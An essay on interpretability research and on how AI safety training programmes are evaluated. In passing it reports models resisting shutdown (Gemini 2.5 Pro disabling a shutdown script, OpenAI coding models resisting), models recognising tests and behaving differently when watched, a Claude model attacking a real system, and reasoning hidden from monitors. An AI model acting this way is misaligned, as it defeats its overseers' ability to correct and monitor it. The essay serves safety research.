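|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects of ROME | Hackathon | An edited language model | Test prompts | Find flaws in a published method |
| Backup heads | Hackathon | GPT-2 Small | Disabling heads | Explain a known circuit further |
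| Readable neuron examples | Hackathon | A language model | Deleting and swapping words | Build a tool |
| Connect Four | Hackathon | A toy network | Searching for human concepts | Explain how it plays |
| The "an" neuron | Hackathon | GPT-2 Large | Activation patching | Explain one choice of word |
| Permutations | MATS | Toy networks | Tests from modular addition | Compare learned algorithms |
| Neurons for phrases | MATS | Open language models | Probes limited to a few neurons | See how models store features |

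The other nine are from 2025–26:

| Project | Route | What they studied | Method | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in Gemma | MATS sprint | Gemma 9B | Sparse autoencoders | Find circuits more cheaply |
| Decisive sentences | MATS | A reasoning model | Reruns and attention patterns | Explain what settles an answer |
| Controlled fine-tuning | MATS | A model in training | Removing unwanted directions | Stop it learning the wrong lesson |
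| Effects of reasoning training | MATS | A reasoning model and its base model | Comparing predictions, steering | Find what the training added |
| The Assistant persona | MATS | A chatbot's default character | Open-ended exploration | Understand and control it |
| Autoencoder designs | MATS | Artificial data | Experiments by an AI agent | Improve a tool |
| Predicting effects of edits | Anthropic | AI agents with activation-reading tools | Comparison with agents without them | Test the tools |
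| J++ lens | Anthropic | Open models | Refining an existing lens | Improve a tool |
| Turn-averaged autoencoders | Anthropic | Conversations | Sparse autoencoders | Adapt a tool |

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the Google DeepMind team's statement from December 2025, describes three of the later MATS projects. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a narrower task. Sometimes every training example contains a misleading cue that developers can't remove from the data. After several failed attempts, Casademunt and Juang stopped the model from learning the cue by deleting the directions for unwanted concepts from its activations. The method also helps prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

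Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait". Given the "Wait", the base model could reconsider its answer fairly well by itself, so it seemed to lack only the ability to tell when to do so. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to apply a steering vector that made the base model reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

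Christina Lu's team started with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They explored for a month or two without a clear goal, until they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to represent the Assistant. They could then ask whether holding a model to that direction made it harder to trick into breaking its rules.

The early projects fit the prediction fairly well. Two used toy networks, at least two used GPT-2 models, and four of the seven were about a single narrow task. Later researchers still mostly used open models and simple methods, but they studied bigger models and asked broader questions. Of the later projects, only the Gemma sprint was about a handful of narrow tasks.

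So a project's size limits which methods it can use more than which subjects it can cover. Good open models and larger computing budgets explain part of the change. Some fellows also had more time than the prediction was based on. For example, Lu's team explored for longer than Nanda's entire two-week sprint.

The sample is biased towards successful projects. Five of the early projects won hackathon prizes, and the DeepMind team chose its three examples to illustrate research it admired. Failed projects might look more alike across the two periods.

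### Nanda's list of fads

In September 2025 Nanda warned newcomers that interpretability has fads, which are popular for a year or so, make some progress and then run into limitations. Someone catching up on old papers may not realise that other researchers have moved on.

His first example was the study of toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own research on grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. He thought this research had shown that such models are sometimes interpretable, but he doubted that more detailed findings would apply to real language models because the toy models are so artificial.

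The next fad was finding circuits by intervening on a model's components, as researchers had done for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Nanda still recommends learning the techniques, but he complains that once researchers had found the important heads, they had no obvious next step. The heads often had several functions, which researchers lacked the tools to separate. He now thinks a new paper should use a circuit to discover something less obvious about the model.

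He also thought the field was at the tail end of a fad for incremental work on sparse autoencoders, such as small improvements to the design and papers that simply applied an autoencoder to one more task. He included papers he had worked on in this criticism. He made exceptions for substantially different methods and for projects that used autoencoders to investigate something else.

The DeepMind team's experience shows why this fad suited short projects. Researchers could score an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilt a model's activations from a few features, so they always had a number to improve. But nobody knew what a given score was good for. If one design preserved 90 per cent of a model's performance and another 92 per cent (invented figures), researchers couldn't tell what the extra two points would let them do. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from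 December 2025, that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

The team learned more by testing what autoencoders could do. They had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody was looking for. While studying why models invent facts in another MATS project, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across features that seemed to show whether a model recognised the person or thing in a question. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

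Nanda recommended several newer subjects in their place. One was model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular trait, such as a hidden goal. Like a toy model, a model organism gives a newcomer a known right answer, but in a more realistic setting. He also recommended reasoning models and automated interpretability, which uses language models to do the investigating. Interest in automation extends beyond his circle. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, suggests letting users question and edit models in ordinary language.

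These could become fads too. Nanda presents his list as his own opinion and tells readers who disagree to go ahead anyway.

### From complete explanations to useful tests

More broadly, Nanda changed his mind about the purpose of interpretability. He had been very excited about reverse engineering whole models, but by September 2025 he thought this was "basically doomed". He believed a model has some understandable structure that drives its important actions, plus a long tail of increasingly obscure rules of thumb. Researchers can often ignore the tail, but not if they want to guarantee that a model is safe.

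His favourite example of the alternative comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Researchers computed the difference in activations between two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation, and subtracted this vector while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 per cent. The vector itself might have contained something that caused bad behaviour, but the DeepMind team doesn't think this happened.

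This method is almost the same as the one used for the happiness vector in GPT-2 Small, but with one pair of prompts instead of 32. Anthropic's researchers had also tried sparse autoencoders, which did no better. Nanda has become enthusiastic about linear probes, which he described to 80,000 Hours as "really simple, really boring" and effective.

The DeepMind team now wants every project to have a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. If the goal is to stop models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to remove that difference in one current model. For a project that aims to explain something, a successful prediction can be enough, as long as the explanation matters for safety.

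Parts of this approach suit newcomers well. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working, and it starts with the cheapest methods. For example, it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority, and added a sentence saying that shutdown came first. Gemini then always complied, so they stopped without examining a single activation. (Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.)

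Choosing a model is harder for newcomers. The DeepMind team doesn't count toy models or GPT-2 Small among its good places to explore, because the findings may be quirks that don't apply to advanced models, and it holds projects on them to a higher standard. This rules out much of the early problem list for research, though not for practice.

### Did easy entry lead people to the wrong problems?

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, had criticised the field on similar grounds in 2023. He argued that toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and methods that didn't scale had made mechanistic interpretability relatively unproductive. To explain a network completely, researchers have to turn it into a readable program, which resembles the hard problem of getting computers to write programs. Writing out modular addition by hand wouldn't count as progress on that problem. Casper thought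 toy interpretability problems were similarly much easier than real ones, so solving them was weak evidence that the approach would work. He also expected work on toy problems to lead eventually to competitive engineering tools, but saw no clear trend in that direction after about six years.

The entry routes could easily have made this worse, because a beginner could copy the code for modular addition or the indirect-object circuit, but nobody had written an exercise on deception in a large model. The DeepMind statement lists Casper among the people who made many of its points earlier and influenced the team.

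One reply is that beginners' projects are for learning. Nanda tells people not to worry about fads or originality in their first mini-projects, and to choose more carefully once they have done several. This is a good defence of a three-day exercise, but a weaker one of a fellowship paper, which takes months of full-time work and some of a mentor's limited time.

Others answered Casper by arguing that small cases are an easy place to try immature methods, since researchers can discard whatever doesn't scale. Sparse autoencoders are a good example. Anthropic's influential 2023 study used them on a one-layer model, as Cammarata recounts, and researchers later applied them to far larger models and used them to uncover a hidden goal. But much of 2024 then went into refinements that the DeepMind team regrets, so small cases can produce a useful tool without showing how much more work it deserves.

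Short projects should also help the field drop bad ideas quickly. The LASR Labs team found the absorption problem within two months of the release of Google's autoencoders. But speed only helps if a project's results could count against the idea. A dozen quick papers that each improve the reconstruction score would not help the field decide whether to continue working on autoencoders. Newcomers may also be slow to hear that experts have changed their minds. Three of the nine later projects in the sample centred on sparse autoencoders, two of them in 2026. The researchers may have had good reasons, since Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls autoencoders a valuable tool in its introduction to the turn-averaged version.

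Casper's criticism therefore seems right about many early papers, especially those that only found one more circuit. But it doesn't show that the researchers would have chosen more important problems if the easy ones had been unavailable. The DeepMind team itself finds it hard to tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse engineering.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal a few days after the DeepMind statement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that researchers have continued to find simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully, including in OpenAI's work on models with few connections. He thinks a mechanistic explanation is most valuable when several explanations fit a model's observed behaviour. For example, a model that seems to stop cheating after more training may have become honest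 or learned to hide its cheating better, and behavioural tests alone might not distinguish the two.

A commenter on the DeepMind statement objected to its whole way of choosing projects. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a scientist who must explain in advance how a project will be useful may never attempt anything as important. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But the team still expects researchers to do too much of it because they enjoy it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, also from December 2025, says that both camps have identified something important and missed something.

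This disagreement affects the value of toy models. If the goal is to explain everything in a network, a very small network is a fair first test. Apollo Research suggested writing Python code for every rule researchers could find in a tiny language model trained on children's stories, then checking how well the code predicted text. If it did much worse than the model, the researchers would have missed a lot. Lee Sharkey, who proposed a related project on the same list, thought that if researchers couldn't explain a very simple case, they had little hope with complicated ones.

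Experienced researchers still do such work. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer to study connections that seem important in the weights but are useless or harmful in practice. Superposition can make weights misleading by leaving strong connections between features that never occur together. They scored each connection by how much it affected the output and whether the effect helped, which required a model small enough to break down into all its connections.

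Cammarata's claim that neurons are already "clean" is newer and more optimistic. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, using a different model and weaker tools. If the new estimate is right, newcomers could go back to studying individual neurons, in much larger models than GPT-2, without first training an autoencoder.

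The percentages are rough because they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what qualifies as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the research but recalls that people wanted interpretability to explain and predict harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A label that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations. Testing Cammarata's labels on unusual prompts would be a good newcomer project for either camp, since it requires an open model and patience but no new method.

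### How much did one mentor shape the topics?

Nanda was connected to all seven early projects in the sample. He helped judge the four from the first hackathon, commented on the public version of the "an" neuron work, and worked on both MATS papers. The AI safety podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him that February about transformer circuits, induction heads and grokking, at a time when he was producing resources for people entering the field. A newcomer could find a question in his list, learn the method from his tutorial, run the experiment with his software and submit the result to him.

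This exaggerates Nanda's influence, because his own accounts are one of the main sources on early projects. He also took some of these topics from others. Redwood Research found the indirect-object circuit, and Anthropic did much to start the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. Nanda probably had more effect on how many newcomers took up a topic than on which topics the field invented.

Newcomers didn't always follow him either. Some kept claiming problems from his old list after he disowned it, and other MATS mentors, such as Sharkey, steer fellows towards their own interests.

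Nanda or his DeepMind team had a clear role in four of the nine later projects. Another four came through Anthropic's fellowship or the MATS stream of Jack Lindsey, who is at Anthropic. Nanda's share has therefore fallen, but researchers at two companies guided almost all of the projects in this small sample. Both groups have now changed direction for similar reasons, so newcomers may hear less from people who think the change is a mistake.

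### Small projects after December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its output and on tracing the causes of unwanted actions. Lindsey also lists basic research on how models think and generalise. A newcomer working alone can't do some of this work. Investigating why Claude attacked a real system, for example, requires Claude's activations and Anthropic's records of the incident.

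The tools are more accessible. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A close match means the description preserved much of the information, but training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it in its output. The team released its code and trained versions for popular open models, so a pair of newcomers could spend a sprint looking for descriptions that sound convincing but are wrong.

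A fellow-led project from October 2026 is similar in size. It improved Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which estimates what concepts a model represents partway through its layers by averaging measurements from many positions in text, some of which add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the new version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. The project came with public code and a demonstration on an open model with 27 billion weights.

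Small projects can still contribute to a leading company's work, but the J++ lens refines a recent tool and adds an improvement from another variant, the R-lens. The incremental autoencoder papers built on earlier work in much the same way. Whether work on lenses becomes another fad will depend on whether people use them to catch problems that simpler methods miss. Karvonen and colleagues' fellowship study found no clear benefit from activation-reading tools in its test.

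The cheapest projects, in which a newcomer investigates a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading its reasoning and changing the prompt, may become less informative for another reason. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, newcomers will again need access to activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models.

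## Do these programmes produce researchers who would not have emerged anyway?

Programmes often report how many of their former participants now work in AI safety. This figure does not distinguish between three possible effects: teaching people something, bringing them into the field sooner, and adding researchers the field would otherwise have lacked.

Suppose a physicist goes through MATS and gets an interpretability job in 2026. Without MATS, she might have got a similar job a year later, or she might have stayed in physics. Even if she would have stayed in physics, the field gains a researcher only if the employer couldn't have hired someone equally good instead.

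A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and this can be much smaller than its placement figure. When ARENA's summer 2026 course ended, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but ARENA reported that all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about directly because the participants were in ARENA's building.

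### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, examined what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. The programmes included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, Apart Research, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI for the first search, then checked every figure against the programmes' own pages.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
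|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of its outcome survey | 2 |
| Caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

LASR Labs says that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but Thomas-Walters found the figure only in recruitment posts. BlueDot says that a quarter of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it does not define such a role or give the number of graduates.

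The audit covers only published evidence. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results. Those investigations may be good, but outsiders can't check them. A funder choosing among grants also doesn't necessarily need to know what would have happened to each fellow without MATS.

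The audit prompted at least one organisation to publish more. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, released an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a response rate, a full cost per outcome and caveats, but no comparison group, which ML4Good hopes to add for its next cohort.

### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams, was the only programme in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Kidd thinks the camp did so because it was struggling to raise money, whereas better-funded programmes had less reason to.

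Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research (2024) looked up the careers of 101 people from three of the camps. They counted as possible new researchers those who had published nothing on AI before the camp and something afterwards. They excluded papers from the camp project itself, which sensibly avoids crediting the camp twice for the same work. Twenty-one people qualified. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

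They also ran a survey, in which four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. Those four are 17 per cent of respondents, but only 1.6 per cent of the camps' 249 participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't respond.

Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10 per cent. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on their judgement of eight careers, and they point out that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety. Some of the eight might have published anyway. The assessment also discloses that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

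### What MATS alumni reported

In 2024, 72 people from the first four MATS cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, answered a survey by the programme, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of those who answered, 78 per cent were doing alignment research: 49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent independently.

The response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share doing alignment research could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the 85 who didn't answer were doing it, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people whose careers have gone well are probably more willing to respond.

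Seventy-eight per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This presumably means 78 per cent of the 68 per cent who had published any alignment research, or about 38 people. MATS didn't separate "possibly" from "probably", and "possibly" is a weak claim. The question was also about the publication rather than the person. Someone who wrote a paper with a MATS mentor can truthfully say that it wouldn't exist without MATS, even if they would have written a different one elsewhere. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum.

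Ten per cent of respondents said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months. These figures are modest, but they may leave out people who thought their work wouldn't have existed at all without MATS. Only 8 per cent said that MATS had made their publication much better.

The survey offers some support for the claim that MATS teaches people something. Asked how MATS had helped them in hiring rounds, 49 per cent mentioned research or technical skills, and 38 per cent mentioned a stronger record to show employers. But *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, a section of the unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS data, reports that in a later survey of 123 alumni, respondents mostly credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV, not with developing their skills directly. The main page of that analysis, *MATS fellow selection*,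 says the later survey should be treated as an upper bound, because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

Thomas-Walters was most struck that 30 per cent of alumni in the 2024 survey would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it helps them. That may be true, but the figure is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the survey didn't ask whether these people could have done without the mentor, the office and the other fellows. 72 per cent of alumni called mentorship either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value.

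A few alumni thought that MATS had set them back, an effect that placement figures do not measure. One would probably have become a better engineer by staying in their existing job. Another came away feeling out of place in AI safety and less interested in it.

Self-reports can also be favourable when a programme has failed. NextBillion, a website about business and development, describes a programme meant to teach farmers better practices. More farmers were enthusiastic about it than critical of it, but an evaluation that included a randomised trial found that it had failed to increase their knowledge. MATS fellows may be better judges of what they have learned, but they have the same difficulty in imagining what they would have done without the programme.

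Kidd said in his reply to the audit that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. MATS doesn't appear to have published it by early December 2026.

### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing fellows with applicants who scored just below the admission cut-off. Ratings of newcomers are so noisy that the two groups should be similar in ability. She would check how many people in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and secondarily how many had published. An evaluator could find most of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings without a survey. The programmes already have the application scores, but would need applicants' consent or a documented legal basis to use them for research.

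In an invented example, 80 per cent of 60 fellows and 60 per cent of 60 near-misses are doing safety research later. The gap is 20 percentage points, and its 95 per cent interval is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{60} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{60}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.16$$

or about 4 to 36 points. At the low end the programme made the difference for two or three of its 60 fellows, and at the high end for about 22.

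The calculation assumes that the two groups were equally promising, but the fellows had higher scores. A *regression discontinuity design* corrects for this. The evaluator plots later success against application score, fits one line to the people below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Ability should rise smoothly with the score, so a jump in success at the cut-off is evidence that admission had an effect.

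Suppose each extra mark on the application raises the chance of doing safety research by 8 points, and near-misses average half a mark below the cut-off and fellows half a mark above it. The lower line then reaches 64 per cent at the cut-off and the upper one starts at 76, a jump of 12 points. The other 8 points of the original gap arose because the fellows were stronger applicants.

This correction roughly doubles the margin of error, from 16 points to 32, if the scores are spread evenly on both sides. The interval would then run from −20 to 44 points, which is too wide to be useful. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so combining ten such cohorts would cut it to about 10 points and narrow the interval to roughly 2 to 22. Few programmes could supply ten cohorts of 60 by themselves (LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time), which is why Thomas-Walters wants them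 to pool their data. The pooled result would be an average, so it wouldn't show which programmes worked.

### Complications at MATS

MATS would be hard to study with the full regression design because its mentors make the final choice and don't all use the same score. The central screen in summer 2026 did use a score, but mentors almost never wanted applicants who had only just passed it. Passing the screen therefore barely changed a borderline applicant's chance of becoming a fellow, so there would be no jump at the cutoff to measure.

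The waiting list is more promising. The 63 or so people MATS put on it that summer are a natural comparison group for the fellows. Mentors may or may not have had good reasons for preferring the fellows. A fellowship at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a similar two-step process, in which staff can depart from the reviewers' recommendations. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* found that those recommendations predicted later research independence better than the staff's discretion did. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that candidates were stronger because a decision-maker favoured them.

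Rejected applicants also apply again. About 26 per cent of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to the unsigned analysis. If MATS raised everyone's chances by 20 percentage points but a quarter of the near-misses got in the following year, the measured gap would be 15 points. Near-misses who joined LASR Labs or SPAR instead would shrink the gap further.

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out can also create a bias in the opposite direction, by counting the harm of rejection as a benefit of the fellowship. Williams reports in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* that scientists who narrowly missed an early-career grant won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly succeeded, partly because they applied for less. Some people similarly give up on AI safety after a rejection. If MATS didn't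 exist, nobody would be rejected by it, so near-miss applicants may do worse than they would have without the programme.

Studies of NIH fellowships also suggest that the effect could be small. Jacob and Lefgren used a regression discontinuity design on applications from 1980 to 2000 and found that a postdoctoral fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, or about 20 per cent more. They suggest that the effect was limited partly because unsuccessful applicants found other funding. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, found that the same kind of fellowship raised the chance of winning a later research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points.

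An evaluator would need about 1,100 fellows and as many near-misses to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 75 to 80 per cent with a simple comparison. MATS has 631 alumni in total. Its effect may well be larger than the NIH's, because applicants for postdoctoral fellowships have already had years of supervision, while many newcomers to interpretability have had none. But a null result from one or two cohorts wouldn't show that a programme had failed.

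### Accelerating people who would have come anyway

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be wholly responsible for their being hired. MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, and he presumes they would go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as a job at a leading AI safety organisation.

The last point is good evidence that fellows expected MATS to be better than their alternatives, but not of how much better it was. As Thomas-Walters pointed out in response, acceleration is also easier to measure than Kidd's reply might suggest, because an evaluator can compare how long fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection took to get their first research job.

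Her 18-month outcome couldn't show whether the programme added researchers or only sped up people who would have emerged anyway. An evaluator would need to check outcomes at least twice to tell. In the invented example, if the near-misses caught up and reached 80 per cent after five years, the programme only sped people up. If they stayed at 60 per cent, it probably kept some people in the field who would otherwise have been missing.

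The value of bringing a researcher into the field early depends partly on how soon someone expects AI to transform the world. Kidd thinks there are probably only a few years left before AI reaches human level. If only the next five years of research count, bringing someone in a year early is worth about a fifth as much as adding a researcher for the whole period. Over a 40-year career, it would be worth a fortieth.

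Some people wanted MATS to choose among its best applicants by lottery for one round, which would give the clearest answer. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that MATS cannot impose fellows on them. He considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, and he doesn't want to waste the mentors' time on weaker fellows. He also pointed out that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

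These are fair objections to a lottery across the whole intake. A mentor who couldn't choose between two applicants would lose little by tossing a coin, though each cohort might contain only a few such pairs. The objections don't apply to a study of past applicants, because the mentors have already chosen and someone would only need to look up what happened to the applicants afterwards.

### A few exceptional people

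Another objection, from an organiser at ML4Good, is that a near-miss comparison measures the effect of admission only on people near the cut-off. The person ranked 15th hardly differs from the one ranked 16th, but the programme mainly exists for the best three in the cohort, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined.

Thomas-Walters accepts that her design would help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, and is less suited to deciding whether the programme should exist. But she thinks exceptional people are the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make less difference to them than to people near the cut-off.

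Her argument is more convincing about getting a job than about founding an organisation, which can depend on meeting the right person at the right time. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought that something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. If Hobbhahn is right, Apollo alone could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, but he may be wrong, because people tend to see the path they took as the only one available.

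If one fellow in 60 produces half of a cohort's value, comparing the total achievements of 60 fellows and 60 narrowly rejected applicants mostly shows which group happened to include such a person, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help much. Evaluators could learn more by finding out what else the most successful alumni could have done at the time, from their other applications, job offers and plans. Programmes could record this at admission, before anyone knows who will succeed.

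### Screening for employers

Even a programme that taught nothing could help employers by identifying good candidates. Small organisations have little time to assess hundreds of applicants, and a place at MATS is evidence that a mentor chose the applicant from a large field. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service, and suggested measuring its value by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

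The later MATS survey, in which alumni mostly credited connections and a stronger CV, fits this explanation. But if screening is the main benefit, a three-month fellowship is an expensive way to provide it, and some fellows succeed in place of people who narrowly missed out. One supporter of a lottery suggested giving the losers a certificate showing they were good enough to get in. This would also help test whether the fellowship itself adds anything. If employers hired certificate-holders as readily as fellows, most of the career benefit would come from selection, and if they preferred the fellows, the three months probably added something.

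Screening also affects who gets a job more than how many jobs there are. In her audit, Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, while the field was short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If junior researchers are plentiful, an employer who loses one good candidate can probably find another. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on whether its alumni's jobs would otherwise have gone to someone equally good.

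### Interpretability is rarely counted separately

All these figures cover whole programmes. MATS's 2024 survey combines interpretability fellows with fellows in other subjects, and AI Safety Camp's eight possible converts may have worked on any area of AI safety. ARENA reports interpretability separately only in its participants' self-assessments.

Within interpretability, Nanda could compare the eight or so people he takes into each research phase of his stream with the next eight. With groups that small, a 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 44 points, so he would need to combine many cohorts. The next eight have also been through the exploration phase, so the comparison would measure only what the research phase adds, not what the whole route does for a newcomer.

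The answer would also depend on which outcome is measured. Someone who trains in interpretability and then takes a job testing models for dangerous abilities counts as a success for an AI safety programme, but not as an additional interpretability researcher.
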